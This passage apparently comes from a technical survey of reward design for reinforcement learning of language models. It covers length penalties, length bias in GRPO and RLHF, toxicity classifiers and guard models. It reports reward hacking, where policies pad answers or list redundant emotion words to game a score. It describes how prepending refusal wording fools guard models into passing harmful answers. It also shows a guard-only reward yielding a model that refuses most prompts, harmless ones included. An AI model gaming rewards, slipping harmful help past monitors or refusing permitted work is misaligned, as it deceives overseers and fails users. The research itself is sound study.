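Here "clip" replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Because of the 0.5, a correct answer slightly over the maximum length still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

The next table shows these rewards for a short wrong answer and a long correct one. The cap, the reference, the target and the maximum are all 1,000 tokens, and the penalty per token is 0.0003, the value of α in *L1*'s target formula.

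| Length reward | Wrong, 200 tokens | Correct, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 0 | 0 |
| Linear penalty on every answer | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Linear penalty on correct answers only | 0 | 0.40 |
| Penalty relative to the group mean | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Target length | −0.24 | 0.70 |
| Soft maximum, correct answers only | 0 | 0.20 |

With a linear penalty on every answer, a correct answer scores below a wrong one once it is more than 3,333 tokens longer. The penalty does more harm on prompts that the policy always gets wrong. The rewards for those answers differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies the difference, as it did with the four equally good answers. The policy therefore learns to stop reasoning early on problems where it may need to reason for longer.

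*HMPO* (2026) multiplies the length reward by correctness, so a model gains nothing from short wrong answers. A correct answer of length n earns min(1, cos(πn/2b) + λ) if it is shorter than an adaptive budget b. But a correct answer that reaches the budget earns 0, the same as a wrong one.

Rewarding only correct answers leaves the opposite problem, on prompts that the policy always gets right. There too the rewards differ only through length, so a penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages. Developers choose a small λ so that length matters less than correctness, but under GRPO this works only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with correctness often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

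Some methods adjust the length penalty for each prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which samples several answers to each prompt and penalizes each token more heavily when most of the answers are correct. Long answers to hard problems are therefore penalized less than equally long answers to easy ones.

### Training to a token budget

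Aggarwal and Welleck took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it further on a set of 40,000 mathematics problems. They added to each problem an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. After 700 steps with the target formula, the model's average output length on mathematics benchmarks was within about 3 per cent of the requested length. Because this figure is based on an average, outputs that are too long can offset others that are too short. The error was 20 to 40 per cent on tasks further from the training data.

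This model, L1-Exact, was about 1 per cent less accurate than the same model trained without a length constraint. Another 120 steps with the maximum formula produced L1-Max, which matched the unconstrained model's accuracy, sometimes with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. An exact target can encourage padding. If a prompt requests 2,000 tokens and the solution needs 300, the policy gets a higher reward by padding.

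Across four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 46.2 per cent correct with 720 tokens, while a conventional Qwen model of the same size averaged 41.0 per cent with 752. With 816 tokens, L1-Max reached 47.8 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, with 840. Training on a length reward can teach a model to use a small token budget well. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same training sequence in a developer's own model, with about 300 steps on the target formula and 100 on the maximum, and budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

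*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with answers that hit a hard cap. Developers usually punish a truncated answer, even if its reasoning was sound and merely ran out of room. *DAPO* describes this as reward noise, but the error always falls on long answers, so it is structured error in the sense defined earlier. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30 to 36 per cent. A later change added a soft penalty:

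penalty = 0 if n ≤ 16,384

penalty = (16,384 − n) / 4,096 if 16,384 < n ≤ 20,480

penalty = −1 if n > 20,480

In this system, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the soft length penalty. The penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and to 0 at the length limit, which is still well above the reward for a short wrong answer. The AIME score rose from 38 to 41 per cent when the researchers added the penalty, a gain of about one problem. They added their changes one after another, so the separate contribution of each is uncertain.

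Where the penalty falls within the answer also matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut reasoning length by over 56 per cent on average. A fixed penalty for each reasoning step severely damaged performance on AIME. With a total penalty divided evenly between the steps, the model averaged 53.4 per cent correct with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which divides the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, about a quarter fewer.

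### Length in rewards that never mention it

A developer can also reward length by accident. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in RLHF on Llama-7B, an early open model. They used three sets of preference data: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and preferences that a program generated for dialogue (RLCD). They grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin before and after PPO. A gain within a bin cannot come from a large change in length, whereas the rest of the total gain comes from a shift towards longer answers.

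| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

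On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The human choices favoured length only slightly, in 55.7 per cent of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification to the training of the reward models, which made little progress on most pairs and were confident mainly on those where people had preferred the longer answer.

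For the last row of the table, the researchers discarded the learned reward and used

r = 1 − |n / T − 1|

with a target T between 120 and 250 tokens. The resulting policies won about as often as those that PPO had trained on the learned reward models. The judges in these contests were language models, which may favour length themselves. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons, while the policy trained on length won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the wins. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made repetitive filler expensive, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. Without that penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53 per cent.

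Attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. Subtracting a length penalty from the learned reward stopped training from converging on two of the three datasets. Balancing the preference pairs by length left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, with 52.6 per cent accuracy. On Stack, the same balancing produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than those of the starting model. These answers won 57 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO, which suggests that much of the extra length on technical questions was padding.

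Evaluation can carry the same bias. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to its verdicts:

chance of winning = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction)

The first term represents the model's quality, the last term represents how well it does on instructions of varying difficulty, and φ represents how the judge responds to length. Because the tanh function levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

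The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent before the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent after it. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this improvement fell short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

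A regression like this cannot show why longer answers win. If they win because they include a step that shorter ones omit, setting the length term to zero removes credit for that step as well as for padding. Concise answers still scored 8 points below standard ones after the correction, which could be leftover bias or a real loss of information. Dubois and colleagues also had to limit the size of φ. Otherwise, a developer could have truncated a model's poor answers, and the regression would have attributed the losses to length.

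### The length bias in GRPO

Training can change the length of answers even when the reward has no connection with length. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but its original objective averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this weakens the penalty on each token of a poor answer as the answer gets longer. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer carries a weight of −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token answer carries only −0.001. Among good answers, the tokens of shorter ones are reinforced more strongly, so the policy drifts towards short correct answers and long wrong ones. The argument requires only a reward below the group mean, so it applies equally to training on a readability formula or a classifier.

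Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four equally good answers, a gap of 0.001 would then produce advantages of only ±0.0005. Length penalties would likewise stay small in groups where every answer is correct.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after improvement in the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. They also found GRPO's division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. *DAPO*'s remedy is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts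 equally.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the diagnosis: a different training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO's wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early and a later checkpoint, while correct answers stayed at 212. Those averages come from only 100 grade-school problems, so the growth could be chance. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is not very significant in GRPO, because positive and negative examples roughly balance within a step, but is stronger in GSPO, a variant that works with the probabilities of whole answers. The constant divisor is a trivial change, so a developer who wants to know how a reward affects length has good reason to use it.

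### Long lists of emotion words

A reward for matching words can lead to verbosity even when an answer is only a list. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a short video and name the emotions of the person in it. The reward compared the model's words with those of human annotators, after merging synonyms, grouping related emotions using five "emotion wheels" (diagrams that sort emotions into families) and removing duplicates. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted groups that are right) with recall (the share of annotated groups that the model found).

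The trained model produced long lists full of redundant words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't lower this score, while every extra word might match an annotation. If "happy" is right, adding "joyful" and "glad" leaves the precision at 1. Listing words from different groups can also raise the expected score. Suppose happiness and sadness are equally likely and only one is correct. Naming one gives an expected score of 0.5. Naming both gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a guaranteed score of 0.67.

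The researchers multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever the number of predicted words, m, exceeded the number of annotated words, k. They tried three versions:

P₁ = 1 / (m − k + 1)

P₂ = k / m

P₃ = log k / log m

For nine predictions and three annotated words, these give 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50. Lian and colleagues rank P₃ as the most lenient, but it isn't when there is only one annotated word, because log 1 is 0 and P₃ then reduces the reward for any longer list to zero.

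All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but P₁, the strictest, also caused the reward to degrade. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with P₁, P₂ and P₃. The earlier AffectGPT model, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 62.52. The test used the same score as the reward, so the overlong lists scored slightly higher, and judging by these scores alone, a penalty would have seemed unnecessary. Some excess remained in the final model. It scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below AffectGPT on four sentiment datasets, where the task was to recognise a positive or negative attitude. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of nuanced emotion words where a simple label would do.

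### When shorter answers lose something

Length penalties tend to remove padding first and useful reasoning later. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training with three penalty strengths. Early on, shorter answers were more often correct, so the penalty and the correctness reward both favoured them. This correlation weakened as training continued. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length, as the policy went from cutting redundant steps to reasoning too little.

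A per-token penalty makes this likely because it is the same whether or not the tokens help. Suppose that 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.0003 per token, the extra tokens add 0.2 to the expected reward and subtract 0.3, so the policy scores higher without them. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) proposes a shared token budget instead. The policy solves several problems in a row within one token limit, and its reward is the share it completes correctly. Extra reasoning then lowers the reward only if it leaves too few tokens to answer another problem correctly. With four problems, the same 20-point improvement on one of them would add 0.05 to the expected reward as long as the others still fit.

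*APR* (2026) objects to penalties on whole answers because they cannot distinguish redundant passages from necessary steps. DeCS, a method described in the survey of reward modelling, tries to separate the two by counting the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer as necessary and everything after it as redundant. This is a workable definition of verbosity for mathematics, but it treats checking a correct result as redundant, although checking may catch a mistake on the next problem. Models do seem to check less when their length budget is smaller. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about half as frequent, relative to length, in L1's 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token outputs.

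These experiments mostly concern reasoning that leads to an answer a program can check. If the policy cuts too much of the reasoning, correctness falls and so does the reward. Advice and explanations have no such safeguard, because the reader needs the text itself. In *RepQA*, a trained model merged several cholesterol drugs into one vague sentence. It made no false statement, but a linear length penalty would have rewarded the omission. A length reward for such answers needs a separate component that checks which facts remain, as the content score did in *Keep it Simple*.

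## Safety classifiers: what they score and where they err

Developers often add a safety classifier's score to the reward to discourage harmful answers, since a check for missing facts would still pass a complete but dangerous one. A person could work through a readability formula by hand, but a classifier learns its rule from examples. People or programs label many texts, and developers train a network to predict the labels. What the score measures therefore depends on the question the labellers answered and the kind of text they read.

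Two kinds of classifier are common. A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on labelled comments to detect insults, threats, obscenity and similar language. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or harmful.

### Classifiers trained on comments

The company Unitary offers a toxicity classifier called toxic-bert for free download. As Hanu explains in *Detoxify* (2020), Unitary trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on Wikipedia comments from a 2018 competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. For each text, the model returns six probabilities, one for each of the labels toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The labels overlap, so one comment can score highly on several, and the probabilities need not add up to 1.

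For the general toxicity label, up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave the discussion. None of the options covered whether the comment was true or could help somebody commit a crime.

Toxic-bert has an average AUC of 0.986 across the six labels, compared with 0.989 for the best competition entry. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with a label scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it. Many of these pairs are easy to rank because one comment is abusive and the other is ordinary. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can rank several polite answers to one prompt, as GRPO requires.

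Jigsaw's own classifier is Perspective API, an online service that has scored text for publishers and researchers since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives nearly the same definition of toxicity and also lists scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes later versions, which use a single multilingual model that works on characters instead of a fixed vocabulary.

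*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text. The paper also points out that the API's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label if either was true.

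People often disagree about such labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Combining several ratings reduces noise, but the result still depends on who the raters were.

### What a score of 0.8 means

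Conversation AI, the research initiative that developed Perspective's models, said the first version scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. An archived copy of Perspective's front page describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. The score does not measure severity under either description, so a mild swear word that everyone recognises as rude may score higher than a veiled threat that many readers would miss.

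A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80 per cent of the texts scoring 0.8 really carry the label. Calibration depends on how common toxic text is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is correct for such a dataset, and that only 1 in 100 of a policy's answers is toxic. If toxic and harmless answers otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the chance that an answer scoring 0.8 is toxic is

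(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.039

or about 4 per cent. A developer who treated every answer above 0.8 as toxic would mostly be punishing harmless ones. Ranking suffers less, because correcting the scores for this effect changes their spacing and leaves their order alone. But the spacing still matters when a developer adds the score to other reward components.

### Guard models

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, to classify conversations with chatbots. They took prompts from an Anthropic dataset and used internal Llama models to generate cooperative answers and refusals. Specialists at Meta labelled the prompts and answers, producing 13,997 examples, of which three quarters went into training. The labels cover six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons,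 controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.

Llama Guard receives a written list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. The probability of that first word is the score. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", to teach the model to follow whatever list it was given. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning, even though it contains no offensive words.

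In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) added a separate label for refusals. Their classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer refuses the request. They trained it on 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt-answer pairs from their WildGuardMix dataset. They made most of the pairs by instructing several language models to refuse a prompt and then to comply with it. GPT-4 labelled the results.

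The researchers compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with the majority verdict of human annotators. The two agreed on 95 per cent of refusals and 92 per cent of harmful prompts, but on only 82 per cent of harmful answers, the label that matters most for a reward. When three people labelled the separate test set, they also agreed least on harmful answers, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

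Qwen3Guard is a more recent family of guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training data of more than 1.19 million human-written and synthetic examples. The team labelled the unlabelled examples by combining votes from several Qwen models, using a small human-labelled set as a reference. To make the guard less likely to rely on sentence patterns, the team paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a cake. They also trained two models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and used the label "controversial" for items on which the two models' outputs disagreed. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, while loose mode treats them as safe.

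The report compares guards by F1, using precision and recall for the harmful answers. XSTest consists of prompts that tend to trigger too much caution, such as a question about killing a Python process. The last column covers models that generate long reasoning before they answer, and includes both the reasoning and the answers.

| Guard | Average of seven English answer tests | XSTest | SafeRLHF | Reasoning models |
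|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 70.7 | 89.8 | 45.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 67.5 | 88.9 | 42.5 | 59.3 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 79.9 | 94.7 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 78.1 | 86.2 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 83.6 | 92.1 | 70.5 | 84.0 |

The Qwen Team ran these tests itself, and its headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. This makes little difference for answers (83.9 instead of 83.6), but for prompts it raises the 8B model's average from about 86 to 90.0. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard scores about the same as WildGuard (85.8) and slightly below another guard, PolyGuard (87.0).

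The tests also follow different rules about what counts as harmful. On the Qwen3Guard team's own Chinese dataset of politically sensitive answers, Qwen3Guard's 8B model scores 90.4 in strict mode and WildGuard scores 17.7. WildGuard's developers had not trained it on those rules, so its low score doesn't show that it misses what they count as harmful. A developer who uses a guard in the reward adopts its policy on harm as well as its accuracy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) cites the newer guards YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard. Their papers' titles mention adjustable policies and reasoning, so guards' scores are likely to depend more on a written policy in future.

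### From probabilities to a reward

A common way to turn a safety classifier's probabilities into a reward is

r = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities of the harmful categories. Inan and colleagues used the same maximum to obtain one overall score from services that report each category separately. If toxic-bert returned 0.62 for toxic, 0.48 for obscene, 0.35 for insult and less for the other labels, the reward would be 0.38.

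The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring category. Rewriting the answer so that "obscene" fell to 0.10 would not improve the reward unless "toxic" fell as well. The two would often fall together, because most obscene comments also count as toxic. Averaging the six categories instead would understate a serious threat, since a threat probability of 0.95 with zeros elsewhere gives an average of only 0.16.

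With a guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the reward is 1 − P(unsafe). Qwen3Guard adds a middle level, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. If the probabilities are 0.5 for safe, 0.3 for controversial and 0.2 for unsafe, the reward is 0.5 in strict mode and 0.8 in loose mode.

Most answers to ordinary prompts are harmless, and their rewards lie close to 1. As with the four equally good answers earlier, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between these rewards, so the policy learns from incidental wording that changed the classifier's score. Giving the full reward to every answer with a harm score below a threshold, such as 0.1, removes these differences. The threshold has to be set according to how well the classifier is calibrated on the policy's own answers.

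### Offensive wording and harmful help

A toxicity classifier can miss harmful advice that is politely worded. For example, an answer that explains to a jealous partner how to secretly track somebody's movements may be friendly, well organised and free of insults. The classifier will probably give it a low toxicity score because few readers would leave a discussion over its tone, even though the partner could use the advice to harm someone.

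A history student might ask about a propaganda poster and get an answer that quotes a slur from it, explains whom the word targeted and describes how the campaign led to violence. The answer is educational, but Hanu warns that comments containing words associated with swearing, insults or profanity are likely to score as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. With the mapping above, the policy would get a higher reward for leaving out the slur, even if the student had asked what the poster said.

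The same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. A toxicity classifier that receives only the answer gives "Yes, twice that amount should be enough" the same score whether the question was about flour or poison. Adding the request to the input doesn't solve this, because the classifier's training comments were not labelled as answers to requests. An insulting request could also push the toxicity probability close to 1 for every answer, hiding the differences between them. Guard models are better suited because their training data include prompt-answer pairs.

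Rao and colleagues compared several tools on answers to XSTest prompts. The OpenAI Moderation API, whose toxicity labels they treated as predictions of harm, reached an F1 of 46.6. The original Llama Guard reached 82.0, GPT-4 91.3 and WildGuard 94.7. The API's low score supports the distinction between toxicity and harm. But two versions of another guard, Aegis-Guard, scored only 52.8 and 60.4 on the same test, so training a language model for the task doesn't guarantee good results.

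### From comments to answers

A comment on a Wikipedia discussion page is usually short, informal and addressed to another person, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several pages and include headings, code and quotations. Length alone can make a classifier's score unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation didn't mention. That is roughly 80 words of English, so about four fifths of a 400-word answer would have no effect on the reward.

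The classifier can also fail on short texts written for another purpose. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose. They also list studies in which Perspective flagged replies that opposed hate speech and missed hatred that readers could recognise only with background knowledge. These studies did not test chatbot answers, but chatbot answers can contain the same kinds of text.

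Guard models have this problem to a lesser degree. Llama Guard 4 scores 59.3 on output from reasoning models, about eight points below its average for answers. Such output can raise a dangerous idea before rejecting it, so the guard has to classify the passage as a whole.

Many errors involve text written by or about particular groups. In Jigsaw's own early evaluation, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Sap and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2021), note that academic classifiers tend to flag African-American English too often. They report that Perspective does the same and also wrongly flags reclaimed slurs.

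Jigsaw responded with a public competition in 2019. Unitary trained a second classifier for it, on comments labelled for mentions of identities. The classifier scored 0.936 on a measure designed to expose this bias, close to the best entry's 0.947. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer it to toxic-bert, although Hanu's warning about swearing applies to the whole library.

Later checks found large differences between languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A moderator relying on it would on average have removed four times as many tweets in the original German as in English translation. In another case, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

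GRPO cancels errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally, so the bias against German makes no difference when all the answers are in German. If some are in English, they gain an advantage over the German ones, which rewards the policy for switching to English. A bias against a dialect works the same way. When a user writes in African-American English, answers in standard English would tend to score higher than equally polite answers in the user's dialect.

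### Version changes and the end of Perspective

An online classifier can change without warning. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 100,000 texts that other researchers had put through Perspective before September 2020. The number counted as toxic, meaning a score above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. These counts give a drop of 46 per cent, though the paper's text gives 49.

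They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A method for reducing toxicity also looked better, as its average worst-case score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication. Anyone comparing scores for new outputs with old published scores could mistake a change in the classifier for an improvement in the model.

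A downloaded classifier avoids this only if the developer records its exact version. The change history of Unitary's *toxic-bert* on Hugging Face includes a June 2021 correction to the function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, but the entry doesn't name the faulty function. A typical mistake is to use softmax, which makes the six probabilities add up to 1. For a harmless comment with raw outputs of −7 for toxic and −9 for each of the other five labels, the correct function, applied to each output separately, gives a toxic probability of 0.001 and a reward of 0.999. Softmax gives a toxic probability of 0.60 and a reward of 0.40. Hanu's page still has a warning that the Hugging Face models and the Detoxify library give different results.

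Perspective will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage and quota requests after February 2026.

The closure of Perspective affects training more than it affects published evaluations. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers at every step, and the archive has no scores for these. Unless Jigsaw releases the model behind Perspective, nobody will be able to repeat a training run that used it as a reward, or score a new policy on the same scale as older papers.

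Each of the available replacements has a drawback. The Detoxify models come from Jigsaw's competitions and so share much of Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind its "latest" label may change, which recreates the old problem. They recommend open models with fixed versions. A developer who uses a guard model also has to keep a record of the policy text included in the input, because changing a category description can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

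### Refusal wording in guard models

Guard models assess requests and answers together, but they can still rely on a few words. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts are labelled unharmful, while 8,341 of the 10,635 answers that comply with such prompts are labelled harmful. The dataset has no example of an answer that opens like a refusal and then gives dangerous help, so a guard trained on it could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

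GR-Train, the training dataset for a guard called GuardReasoner, shows nearly the same pattern. Only 114 of its 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled harmful. This is probably because researchers collect refusals from models trained to be safe and harmful text from less restricted models.

Feng and colleagues tested for the shortcut by adding a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set. They tried three refusal sentences, and three control sentences that expressed no refusal. The table shows how often at least one sentence of each kind changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

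| Guard | Harmful answers detected before the change | Verdicts changed by refusal wording | Verdicts changed by control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
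| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All the percentages refer to the full set of harmful answers. WildGuard detected only 67.4 per cent of them before the refusal wording was added, so the wording reversed more than half of its correct detections. With the most effective sentence in front, the detection rate falls to about 30 per cent. More complete refusals had a larger effect. The opening words of one sentence changed 4.6 per cent of verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21.4 per cent. WildGuard's separate refusal label would not reliably reveal the added wording, because it changed in only 62 per cent of the cases in which the harm verdict changed.

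The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that respond in more varied ways, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative, so its safe answers have less wording in common. Refusal sentences changed the Nemotron guards' verdicts hardly more often than control text did, which fits the idea that varied data weaken the shortcut. The comparison doesn't prove it, since the guards also differ in size and base model. The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were also within about two points of their control rates on this test.

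Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard differed more when Feng and colleagues moved the refusal to the end of answers from the Aegis2 test set. The move changed 23.9 per cent of Llama Guard 3's verdicts and 4.3 per cent of Qwen3Guard's, while WildGuard's rate rose to 59.4 per cent. A policy trained with a guard as its reward could learn to add refusal wording to harmful answers.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the guards without retraining them, by finding the internal components most responsible for the shortcut and switching them off. For each guard, the search used up to 300 cases in which refusal wording had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary answers to preserve normal behaviour. The repair was applied to the seven guards other than the Nemotron pair and reduced the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7 to 2.9 per cent, but the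 smaller GuardReasoner's was still 11.7 per cent. The repair also worked at other positions in the answer and on a dataset not used in the search. However, the main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the search, so it is unclear how well the repair handles different wording.

Average F1 on unaltered answers fell only from 75.3 to 75.0, but some guards raised more false alarms. The published F1 and detection rates imply that 87 per cent of the answers WildGuard flagged before the repair were harmful, compared with 81 per cent afterwards. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent. If a developer used the repaired version of this guard as a reward, refusal wording would hide fewer harmful answers from it, but nearly half of the answers it flagged on a test set like this one would be harmless.

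## Training a model on a safety classifier's score

A model rewarded only for safe answers can earn the full reward by refusing every request, because a blank refusal is nearly always safe. The Qwen Team measured this failure in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. It trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on harmful prompts, using its own guard model to assign the reward. The reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

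A second version added h, a helpfulness score from a separate reward model:

r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal

r = h otherwise

The table gives the results without extended reasoning. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals.

| Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals |
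|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Guard, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would have a refusal rate of 90.5 per cent. The guard-only model's rate was 96.6 per cent, so on the same assumption it must have refused at least 135 harmless prompts.

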